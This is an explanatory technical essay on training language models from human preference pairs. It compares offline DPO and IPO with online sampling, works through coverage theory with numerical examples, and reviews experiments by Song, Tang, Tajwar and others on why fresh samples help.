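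This test used responses written by other models, so it doesn't directly measure the quality of the policies' own responses. In a separate run on HH with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the reward and the win rate rose together over the whole range that He and colleagues evaluated. With DPO on human-labelled pairs, the win rate peaked and then declined, even as accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving. Rafailov and colleagues had wondered in the original DPO paper whether a slight late drop in their own results was due to over-optimisation. Using human labels directly avoids a separate reward model's mistakes, but the policy can still learn to rank the dataset's responses correctly while its own responses get worse.

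## What does it mean for pairs to cover the responses that matter?

A policy can rank a dataset's responses correctly while its own get worse, because the labels constrain it only on responses that appear in the pairs. Coverage measures how well those responses overlap with the ones a policy would write. For a policy π and a data source μ, it is a limit κ on the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \le \kappa \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

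A small κ means good coverage. If the policy produces a response half the time and the source produces it one time in 100, κ is at least 50. If the source never produces it, κ is infinite.

A learned reward's average squared error on samples from the policy is at most κ times its error on samples from the source, where κ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the source. Suppose the source produces one response with probability 0.01 and the policy produces it with probability 0.5. If the reward is wrong by 1 on that response and right on all others, its average squared error is 0.01 on samples from the source but 0.5 on samples from the policy.

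Here is κ for three possible sources in the earlier example, where the SFT policy produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C is the best.

| Source of responses | A | B | C | κ for the target policy | κ for all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 10 |
| Target policy | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1 | 14 |
| All equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 | 3 |

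Target-policy pairs cover the target policy perfectly, but they cover some other policies worse than SFT samples do, because they rarely include A.

### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two strengths of coverage, taking the reference policy as the data source. Global coverage means that, for every possible policy, the probability of a response is at most κ times its probability under the reference policy. Because this includes policies that always give the same response, every response needs a reference probability of at least 1/κ. This is a very strong requirement for a language model, since a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about one in 10³⁰, and most possible responses are far less likely.

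Local coverage applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. In the three-response example, a KL limit of 0.51 means no policy can give C a probability above one half, so κ falls from 10 to 5. But the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it can stay small even when a rare response becomes much more likely. Raising one response's probability from one in a million to one in 20 gives a KL divergence of only about 0.49, but a ratio of 50,000 on that response. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that the local limit is reasonably small.

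A still weaker condition is that the data cover only the target policy. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this can be enough for a cautious method, which considers all the reward functions that fit the data well and plans for the worst of them. Song and colleagues say that this method is too hard to compute for language models, and they conjecture that a KL penalty can't replace it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives guarantees that depend on coverage but don't require such caution. Kim and colleagues show that coverage can also improve over several rounds of sampling.

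### A policy that fits the labels and still fails

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, using a case with three responses. For example, if the reference policy assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, then with β at 1 and a suitable reward, the target policy assigns them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

Now suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 on both responses in the data. This multiplies each target probability by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, which gives 0.543 and 0.362. Probabilities must add up to one, so the remaining 0.095 goes to the third response. The average squared error on the data is only 0.01, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite because the reference policy never gives the third response. The objective subtracts the KL penalty, so it is minus infinity.

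This mistake doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in the pair. That ratio is still 1.5, so both policies have an average loss of 0.673, as does a policy with probabilities of 0.006, 0.004 and 0.99.

The zero is unrealistic because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. If the reference probability of the third response were one in a billion, the KL divergence would be finite but still bad, at 1.68 compared with 0.02 for the target policy.

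Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that it is unclear whether DPO could output the bad policy in this counterexample. Training starts from the reference policy, and if it could adjust each response's score separately, a response that began with a probability of one in a billion would stay close to that here. The counterexample therefore proves that the loss permits a bad policy, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent would reach one.

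I find another construction in Song and colleagues' appendix more worrying, because it doesn't require any response to have zero probability. Suppose the reference policy gives a response one time in 10,000, and the implicit reward is too high by 10 on that response and correct elsewhere. The average squared error is again only 0.01. If all responses deserve the same reward and β is 1, the resulting policy produces this response 69% of the time.

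### Why bounded rewards help reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for DPO and another for online reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Both guarantees assume that the learned reward has an average squared error of at most ε on samples from the reference policy. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one. With J as the penalised objective, the results are

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(\kappa_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}) = O\big(\kappa_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

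The O means "at most a constant times". DPO therefore needs global coverage, while reinforcement learning needs only the local kind.

The guarantee for reinforcement learning also assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward, and that every learned reward lies between −R and R. The bound on rewards matters most because it limits how far the trained policy can move from the reference policy. The trained policy must score at least as high on the training objective as the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. The trained policy's penalty, β times the KL divergence, therefore can't exceed its gain in reward, and that gain is at most 2R. So the KL divergence is at most 2R/β, and local coverage up to that distance is enough.

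In the example with the rare response, limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 would let its probability rise at most about sevenfold, to 0.07%. Song and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning could fail as badly as DPO without a limit. If the reward model gave an unseen response an unlimited score, the policy would move all its probability to that response. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), has no such limit.

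The difference therefore comes from limiting how far the policy can move, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. If DPO could choose only among policies with a KL divergence below 2R/β, it would have the same guarantee. Song and colleagues approximate this limit with HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples.

Like DPO, RSO trains on fixed pairs, so limits on the reward model's scores don't limit the policy's implicit reward.

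These are worst-case guarantees, and even the better one can be weak. If R is 1 and β is 0.05, for example, the KL limit is 40, and a response could become about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

### Do the pairs have to come from the target policy?

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for sampling near the target policy. They argue that a maximum-likelihood estimate of that policy, meaning the policy that makes the observed data most probable, requires pairs sampled from the target policy. This is wrong as a general claim because their own formula for the preference probability does not depend on how the responses are distributed.

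Supervised fine-tuning needs samples from the distribution the model is meant to learn, because the model learns by imitating them. Preference training instead teaches the model to predict the label for a given pair. The probability of a preference dataset is the probability of drawing its pairs multiplied by the probability of the labels given those pairs. Only the second factor depends on the policy being trained, so the first is a constant that doesn't affect the maximisation. In the same way, you can estimate how rainfall affects crop yields without sampling fields in proportion to how common their rainfall is.

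Gopalan and colleagues make this precise. With unlimited labels, they show, DPO chooses the implicit reward r that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{true}}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{r}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

where n is the number of times each pair appears. If the policy can represent the true reward, every KL term is zero at the right answer, whatever the counts are. The pairs do have to link all the responses, but they don't need to include every combination, since comparing A with B and B with C also fixes the gap between A and C. Any source that can produce every response therefore gives a consistent estimate, meaning one that approaches the target policy as the number of pairs grows.

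*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding result for large but finite datasets. Under mild conditions, if the model can represent the true reward, the estimated parameters are approximately normally distributed around the correct values for any sampling distribution. The source of the pairs affects only how widely the estimates are spread.

### What the source changes

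We can calculate the size of this effect for the three-response example. Suppose each source supplies 1,000 pairs, with both responses drawn independently and labels that follow Bradley-Terry. Pairs of identical responses count towards the 1,000 but add no information. These are the approximate standard errors of the estimated reward gaps (both true gaps are 1) and the resulting average loss on the objective.

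| Source | Error in gap between A and B | Error in gap between B and C | Average loss on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.010 |
| Target policy | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| All equally likely | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

All three sources give the right answer on average. Target-policy pairs are more efficient than SFT-sampled ones because they measure the gap between B and C more precisely, and the target policy writes one of those two responses 93% of the time. Equal sampling is even more efficient here, although for a language model it would mean sampling mostly gibberish.

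Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) give a better argument for RSO in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. They prove that the trained policy falls short on the objective by at most its average error in reward gaps over pairs with one response from the target policy and one from the trained policy. Errors on other pairs matter less, so it makes sense to collect comparisons near the target.

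The choice of pairs also matters once you know roughly where to sample. Feng and colleagues' formula weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The weight is 0.25 when either response is equally likely to be preferred, 0.20 when one has a 73% chance and 0.10 when one has an 88% chance. Close comparisons are therefore the most informative, provided that the two responses would change the model's parameters in different ways. Two near-identical responses would also be evenly matched, but comparing them would provide almost no useful training signal.

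Shi and colleagues study how quickly gradient descent corrects errors in the reward gaps between responses. If both responses in a pair are sampled uniformly, the largest error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. They also propose a mixed sampler, which adds pairs with one response that the current policy favours relative to the reference policy and one that it disfavours. With this sampler, the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bounds are about 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler. The lopsided pairs produce weak gradients, and sampling them more often compensates for this.

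This speed depends on exact gradients and on adjusting every response's score separately, neither of which is possible with a language model. When the gradients are noisy, Shi and colleagues guarantee only that the error falls to about the level of the noise. In their test on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts, the gain was modest. After three rounds, the model's win rate against the reference model was 73.3% with pairs from the reference policy, 78.3% with pairs from the current policy and 80.7% with the mixed sampler. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results.

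Feng and colleagues' sampler, PILAF, is similar. In half the pairs, both responses come from the current policy. In the other half, one comes from a version of that policy moved further from the reference policy and the other from a version moved closer to it. In a second round of DPO on HH prompts, PILAF reached the final reward of the competing samplers with about 40% less training. Here too, the same reward model supplied both the labels and the scores.

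### When the policy can't represent the reward

Consistency depends on the policy being able to represent the true reward. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it is usually misspecified, meaning it can't match the true reward exactly. No setting of its parameters then makes every term in Gopalan and colleagues' sum zero, and the counts n determine which errors remain after DPO training.

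They demonstrate this with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts out uniform and has a single parameter, θ, which makes the probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the first response therefore always lowers the second, which is the best one. With β at 5, the outcome depends on which pairs the dataset contains:

| Pairs in the dataset | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
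|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| First and third only | 0.402 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 1.94 |
| First and second only | 0.301 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 2.03 |

In both cases, the labels follow the true reward and are unlimited in number. Yet training on comparisons of the first and third responses leaves the policy worse than it started, because the only way to fit those labels is to lower the probability of the best response.

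Gopalan and colleagues stress that this happens even though the starting policy covers all three responses equally. But the failure requires one kind of pair to dominate the dataset. If all three pairs were equally common, DPO would raise the probability of the best response.

So a weaker version of Liu and colleagues' claim holds. A policy that can't fit every comparison will fit some better than others, and training on pairs drawn from near the target policy makes it fit best where the target puts most of its probability. This is a reason to prefer such pairs, but maximum likelihood doesn't require them.

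### Responses that appear in no pair

Theorists disagree about what DPO does to a response that the data source never produces. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state a theorem that a gradient descent step leaves the likelihood of such a response unchanged. They conclude that DPO can't promote a good response missing from the comparisons. Song and colleagues' account allows probability to move to unseen responses.

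The conflict comes from what Pan and colleagues' proof leaves out. It updates the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) for each response separately, without requiring the probabilities to add up to one. When the others change, the probability of an unseen response has to change too. Suppose the dataset in the earlier example compares only A with C, and training can adjust each response's score separately:

| Stage of training | A | B (unseen) | C |
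|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A and C equally likely | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Lowest loss | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

B's score never changes, but its probability rises and then falls. DPO in effect gives B a reward halfway between those of A and C, and the final policy matches the target only because that reward happens to be correct.

If the dataset compared only A with B, DPO would treat C as if its reward were 0.5 instead of 2. C's probability would fall from 0.10 to 0.09, although the target policy gives it 0.66. So Pan and colleagues' practical warning can hold even where the theorem doesn't. Song and colleagues observed the opposite in a simulation with 500 independent responses, only half of which appeared in the pairs. The average probability of the unseen half rose during training, although nothing ensured that those responses were good.

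The proof also leaves out generalisation. A language model's parameters affect many responses at once, so training on a comparison of two responses can change the score of a third. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that scores responses by their features. As printed, their three-response example gives the unseen response the lowest reward, but swapping the two reward weights fixes this. The responses then have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the features of the second are halfway between those of the other two. Training on comparisons of the first two alone leads the policy to score the third higher still. With β at 5 and equal starting probabilities, the third response's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.64, and both of the responses in the data become less likely.

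In a larger simulation, they gave each of 100 responses 16 features and used pairs from only the first 50. DPO and reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, while the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell. The data had to cover the range of features here, not each response. But generalisation can also favour the wrong response. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to answer "No" rather than "Never", "Yes" became more likely.

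### What DPO learns from the chosen and rejected responses

Pan and colleagues show that, for responses that do appear in the data, the direction of the update depends on which responses they are compared with. A response becomes more likely if its average win rate in the dataset is higher than the current policy predicts, and less likely if it is lower. (This result also leaves out the requirement that probabilities add up to one.) At the start of training, DPO's prediction is 50% for every pair. B wins 73% of comparisons with A but only 27% with C, so at first it becomes more likely if the source pairs it mostly with A and less likely if the source pairs it mostly with C.

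Another of their theorems describes the policy with the lowest DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here π_w is the distribution of chosen responses and π_l that of rejected ones. The formula doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so it applies even when the labels don't follow any reward function. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the result is π_w, so DPO learns to imitate the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues prove a similar result for small β when the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. The gradient is then close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a KL penalty.

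The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent, but they are not when a labeller picks the winner from two samples. For SFT-sampled pairs in the three-response example, the formula gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 instead of the correct 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

If a response is never chosen or rejected, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula doesn't determine its probability, as in Song and colleagues' counterexample. If a response is sometimes chosen but never rejected, the ratio is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the policy gives it more probability. This can easily happen when a strong model writes all the chosen responses and a weak model writes all the rejected ones, because the two models may have almost no responses in common.

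## Does coverage explain the gap seen in experiments?

If training on fixed pairs does worse than training on a model's own samples because the fixed pairs have poor coverage, then better coverage should close the gap. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by saving every pair from an online training run and reusing the pairs for offline training, but most of the gap remained. Some of their other results, and experiments by researchers who define coverage differently, suggest that coverage matters more than this test implies.

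### Comparing policies at equal KL divergence

The experiment used four sets of human-labelled pairs: TL;DR summaries, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on the human labels and used it to relabel every pair. This "golden" model replaced human judgement for the rest of the experiment.

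The offline run trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online run first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label new responses that the policy generated during training. Both runs therefore depended on the same golden labels, but the online policy learned from them only indirectly, through the preference model.

Both runs used IPO (identity preference optimisation), a relative of DPO with a squared loss:

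$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the default here, the loss asks for a gap of 5 between the two log-ratios. Unlike a hinge loss, it also penalises a wider gap. (The paper's main text prints the target gap as β/2, but its appendix implies 1/(2β), which also fits its description of β as the strength of regularisation.)

Training for longer or with weaker regularisation moves a policy further from the SFT policy, so comparing final checkpoints might only show which run stopped at a better moment. Tang and colleagues instead plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT policy. The golden model judged responses to 2,048 prompts, comparing each checkpoint with a policy trained online using the golden model as the labeller.

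On all four datasets, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT policy. At a given KL divergence the online policy generally won more often, and its best checkpoint was better on every dataset. The difference was largest on TL;DR and helpfulness. The offline results came from runs with several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online run used a single configuration, so better tuning can't explain the online policy's advantage.

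Tang and colleagues treat the offline pairs as roughly equivalent to samples from the SFT policy, because they fine-tuned the policy on the chosen and rejected responses from all four datasets before both runs. This removes most of the initial gap that Guo and colleagues described between the policy and the source of the data. The experiment therefore mainly measures the effect of the gap that gradually opens during training.

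### The same pairs in a different order

The online run took 4,000 steps with 32 prompts each, which produced 128,000 labelled pairs. Offline training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the policy starts from the same place and receives the same updates. Tang and colleagues confirmed this, finding only small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again.

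The shuffled data had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run. It also covered the final online policy well. Even if that policy generated only 1% of the pairs, its coverage ratio κ could not exceed 100, which is tiny for a language model. Yet on most of the datasets, training on the shuffled pairs did little better than training on the original offline ones.

So the order of the pairs matters. In an online run, every pair contains responses that the policy currently generates. In a shuffled run, an early batch may compare two polished responses that the SFT policy would almost never produce, and a late batch may compare two weak ones that the policy no longer produces. The pairs don't have to match the current policy exactly, since performance fell only with heavier shuffling.

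The shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result on Chatbot Arena than on the other datasets, so coverage may explain most of the gap on Chatbot Arena.

Coverage also explained more of the gap when Tang and colleagues switched the loss to a version of best-of-2, which fine-tunes the policy on the better response in each pair and ignores the other. The original offline pairs still did worse than online training on most tasks, but the shuffled online pairs now matched it. One plausible reason is that stale rejected responses do more damage than stale chosen ones. Lowering the probability of a response that the policy no longer writes can shift probability to unintended responses, as in Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, and the best-of-2 loss has no term that pushes down rejected responses.

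Order also mattered less with larger policies. When the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs shrank considerably on two of the three tasks. The gap between online training and training on the original pairs shrank more slowly. Coverage therefore seems to explain more of the difference in larger models, although the paper's abstract says only that coverage and data quality can't convincingly explain it.

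### Pairs from a stronger policy

Another possible explanation is that the offline responses were not good enough. To test this, Tang and colleagues took the online policy after 4,000 steps, sampled two responses to each prompt and had the golden model, which also judged the final test, choose the better one. Both responses in these pairs were high-quality, but a policy trained on them offline improved only slightly on the SFT policy.

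Two strong responses might be too similar to teach much, so they also built pairs with a clearer difference in quality:

| First response from | Second response from | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Online policy, step 4,000 | Online policy, step 4,000 | Slight improvement on SFT |
| Online policy, step 800 | Online policy, step 4,000 | No clear benefit from the added contrast |
| SFT policy | Online policy, step 800 | Much better |
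| Original dataset (close to SFT) | Original dataset (close to SFT) | About as good as the row above, depending on the task |

Including at least one response from the SFT policy in each pair helped. Tang and colleagues suggest that such pairs are nearly on-policy at the start of training, so the policy can make at least one solid step of improvement.

The theory of IPO doesn't predict the gap between data sources. If the data source μ can produce every response, the policy with the lowest loss is the SFT policy reweighted by exp(p/β), where p is a response's chance of beating a sample from μ. Suppose an excellent response always beats a typical SFT response and ties with the strong policy's responses. With SFT samples as the data, p is 1 for the excellent response and 0.5 for a typical one. With the strong policy's samples, p is 0.5 for the excellent response and 0 for the typical one. The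 difference is 0.5 in both cases, so at β = 0.1 the probability of the excellent response relative to the typical one rises by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, with either source. In practice the source made a large difference, and Tang and colleagues conjecture that the theory fails because a real source produces only a small part of the possible responses.

This result is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' argument that pairs should come from the target optimal policy. A policy trained online for 4,000 steps should be a reasonable estimate of that target, yet its pairs barely helped, while Liu and colleagues got their best results from the target-policy pairs that RSO selects.

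Distance from the SFT policy probably explains the difference. RSO keeps 8 of every 64 SFT samples, so on average it can make a response at most 8 times as common as it was in the original samples. This limits the KL divergence from the distribution that supplied the samples to log 8, or about 2.1. Training for thousands of gradient steps has no such limit. RSO may therefore work because it gives a conservative estimate of the target that stays close to the SFT policy. Sampling from a fully trained model would give a closer estimate, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that an SFT policy would learn less from it.

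### Better at ranking, worse at writing

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also serve as a classifier. Given two responses, it classifies as better the one whose probability has risen by the larger factor since SFT, which is the one with the higher h. Tang and colleagues measured how often each policy's classifications matched the golden model's labels.

Offline policies ranked the original pairs correctly 60–70% of the time. Online policies did so slightly less than 50% of the time, no better than guessing, even though they wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. A developer who monitors only ranking accuracy on held-out pairs could therefore easily pick a poor checkpoint.

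The separate preference model was a better classifier than either kind of policy, including on the responses that the online run generated, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from its training data. This could explain part of the online advantage, because the online policy learns from the preference model's labels. But the same model also labelled the shuffled pairs, which did not bring the same benefit.

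The changing training data helps explain the low accuracy of online policies. The loss improves classification only on the current batch, and the next batch comes from a slightly different policy. Training therefore never requires the policy to stay accurate on a fixed set of responses, including old ones it no longer generates.

It is harder to explain why no policy, including those trained online, could rank two of its own samples significantly better than chance. The optimal policy would rank every pair correctly, since its log-ratios follow the true rewards. All the policies in the experiment were therefore probably far from optimal, so theorems about the best possible solution are of limited use in explaining their behaviour.

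### Adding the policy's own samples without labels

Song and colleagues tested their coverage theory from a different direction. Their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), leaves the pairs alone and discourages the policy from moving far from the reference policy. In each step, it

1. computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs;
2. has the current policy write new responses to prompts from the dataset;
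3. compares the probability of each new response under the current policy and the reference policy;
4. updates the policy on the DPO loss plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference policy.

If the policy now gives a sampled response ten times the probability the reference model gave it, the penalty pushes that probability down with a weight of log 10, or about 2.3. The weight is zero if the probability hasn't changed. HyPO doesn't need a reward model because the sampled responses aren't labelled.

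Song and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR with Pythia models, using GPT-4 as the judge. These are averages over three training runs.

| Parameters | Method | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The gain for the smaller model is uncertain because win rates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across runs. The gain is clearer for the larger model. HyPO's win rate was still lower than those published for PPO on the same task.

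With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, the benefit was smaller. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate (adjusted for judges favouring longer answers) from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of this model because of limited computing power.

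Li and Khashabi later tested HyPO on two other 8-billion-parameter models. For Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 18.1% on UltraFeedback, compared with 14.2% for offline DPO, and 18.2% on HelpSteer2, compared with 14.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HyPO's win rate was 2.3 points higher than offline DPO's on HelpSteer2, but the two methods tied at 27.9% on UltraFeedback.

HyPO's results support the idea that offline training goes wrong on responses outside the pairs. They are weaker evidence about coverage itself, because performance improved without any change to the pairs or their coverage. The comparison also gives only one KL value per method, whereas Tang and colleagues give curves, so a larger β or an earlier stop might have given DPO some of the same benefit. But Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations for the online advantage and found evidence that better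 regularisation can't fully explain it.

### When fresh samples matter

Tajwar and colleagues separated on-policy sampling from what they call a negative gradient, which means lowering the probability of bad responses. Online preference training usually combines the two, as PPO does. Offline DPO uses only the negative gradient. RWR (reward-weighted regression) can sample on-policy, but it only raises the probability of responses, giving more weight to better ones.

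Their toy problem had responses of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the algorithms had access to the exact reward. In the version reported below, the reference policy rarely produced the best responses. They also trained language models to write the shortest possible response, an artificial goal that can be measured exactly. In "Min Length", the preference pairs resembled the reference policy's output. In "Skew Length", 95% of the responses had been cut to much shorter lengths, so the pairs covered the goal well but were unlike what the reference policy usually wrote.

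| Method | Toy problem: reward (higher is better) | Min Length: tokens (lower is better) | Skew Length: tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| On-policy PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |

On the toy problem, sampling from the current policy raised IPO's reward from 0.82 to 0.92. Labelling errors can't explain the gain, because the reward was exact. In Min Length, offline and on-policy DPO found the same solution, though the on-policy version took 0.4 hours instead of 1.3. Offline DPO stopped short of the best answer only in Skew Length, where its result varied widely (standard deviation 14.0).

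The contrast between the two length tasks matches Tang and colleagues' finding about strong-policy pairs. Offline DPO succeeded when the pairs were close to the reference policy, even though they were far from the goal, and did worse when the pairs were close to the goal but far from the reference policy.

Training against rejected responses also mattered. In both length tasks, offline DPO produced shorter responses on average than on-policy PPO and RWR, so on-policy sampling did not make up for a weaker loss. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling and training against rejected responses have complementary benefits.

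In a third length task, the best response was of average length, 203 tokens, which the reference policy already produced often. All the methods did about equally well, and fresher samples made little difference to PPO. With a Pythia-1.4B policy and a reward model of human preferences, however, fresher samples did raise the reward. Tajwar and colleagues point out that preference labels often favour responses longer than the reference policy usually writes, so the best responses in real tasks may well be ones it rarely produces.

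### One word, several meanings

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the word "coverage". Tang and colleagues use it for the range of responses in the whole dataset. Song and colleagues use it for the ratio κ between a policy and the data source. Tajwar and colleagues reverse the comparison and measure how likely the dataset's responses are under the reference policy.

The shuffling test is strong evidence that coverage in the first sense doesn't explain the gap. It doesn't refute Song and colleagues' theory, in which offline methods need pairs that cover every policy training might reach. The shuffled pairs covered only the policies that the online run passed through, and training on them in another order can lead to policies they don't cover. But the theory gives worst-case guarantees and doesn't predict that this will happen.

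Shuffling a dataset changes none of these three measures, so they can't capture the effect of order. A measure that compares each batch with the current policy could. In an online run, the policy always covers itself perfectly, so κ equals 1, while in a shuffled run κ can be very large. Kim and colleagues take a similar view, treating coverage as something that changes during training. Defined this way, coverage explains the shuffling result naturally, but this explanation is hard to distinguish from saying that on-policy sampling helps.

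Coverage makes no difference under the ideal assumptions of Swamy and colleagues' equivalence proof. It does matter in Song and colleagues' analysis, because they limit only the reward model's scores.

### Tests on newer models

No newer study repeats the shuffling experiment exactly, but several compare fixed and model-generated pairs on current models. Li and Khashabi kept the loss, labeller and number of pairs the same and changed only the response source. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 27.9% when trained on other models' responses and 27.3% when trained on its own. For Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the rates were 14.2% and 15.2%, respectively. Each model's own responses all came from the SFT policy before training, so they too became stale as the policy changed. If the online advantage comes mainly from sampling from the current policy throughout training,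 a near tie between two fixed datasets is not surprising.

In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), DPO on the model's own responses consistently had a higher win rate than DPO on an existing dataset when the model was Llama3-3B. With Llama3-8B, it only matched the best checkpoints trained on the existing dataset. Training on the existing dataset was less stable at both sizes, with win rates that rose and then fell. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports larger advantages on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for methods that use online samples, but those methods also differ in their losses and in how they select data.

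Other recent work attributes more of the gap to regularisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites the shuffling result as evidence against the coverage explanation and argues that offline losses regularise the policy on the wrong responses. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, these losses put increasing weight on responses that the reference policy would rarely write. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that adjusts sound settings. At a low KL penalty, offline DPO often broke the required output format, while GRPO, an online method, did not. But GRPO was also penalised for every formatting error, so the source of the data wasn't the only difference.

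In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) present the most direct challenge to the need for online data. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, they found that online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. They then made two changes to the offline loss. Every few steps, they replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, and they clipped each token's probability ratio so that extreme values could not dominate the update. With these changes, offline training on the same data matched online training.

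*Humanline* justifies these changes to the loss with a theory of how people perceive probabilities, but the result doesn't depend on that theory. It is consistent with Tang and colleagues' conclusion that a dataset's coverage doesn't determine how well a policy can learn from it, and it shows that a different loss can sometimes replace fresh samples. However, *Humanline* reports that the method closes the gap only if the reference policy gives the offline responses a high enough average probability per token before training begins.

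## Does it help to draw new pairs during training?

RSO estimates the target optimal policy once, before training starts, so it can miss good responses that the SFT policy rarely generates. The alternative is to train in stages, sampling new pairs from the improved policy between stages. If the first stage makes a one-in-1,000 response ten times as likely, perhaps because it resembles others that were preferred, its chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples rises from 6% to 47%.

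### The online DPO loop

The simplest version of online DPO repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to each prompt.
3. Have a judge pick the better response. The judge is usually a reward model or another language model, since people would be too slow.
4. Update the policy once with the DPO loss, keeping the SFT policy as the reference.
5. Discard the pairs and start again with the updated policy.

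The policy now affects the loss both by generating the responses and by assigning them probabilities. Guo and colleagues ignore the effect of generation when they compute the gradient, so each update is an ordinary DPO step.

Developers can also refresh the pairs less often. In periodic sampling, usually called iterative DPO, a frozen copy of the policy generates responses for many updates before a newer copy replaces it. *MaPPO* describes a common version that splits the prompts into equal subsets and uses one subset per round. One-off sampling never replaces the copy and produces the SFT-sampled pairs discussed in earlier sections.

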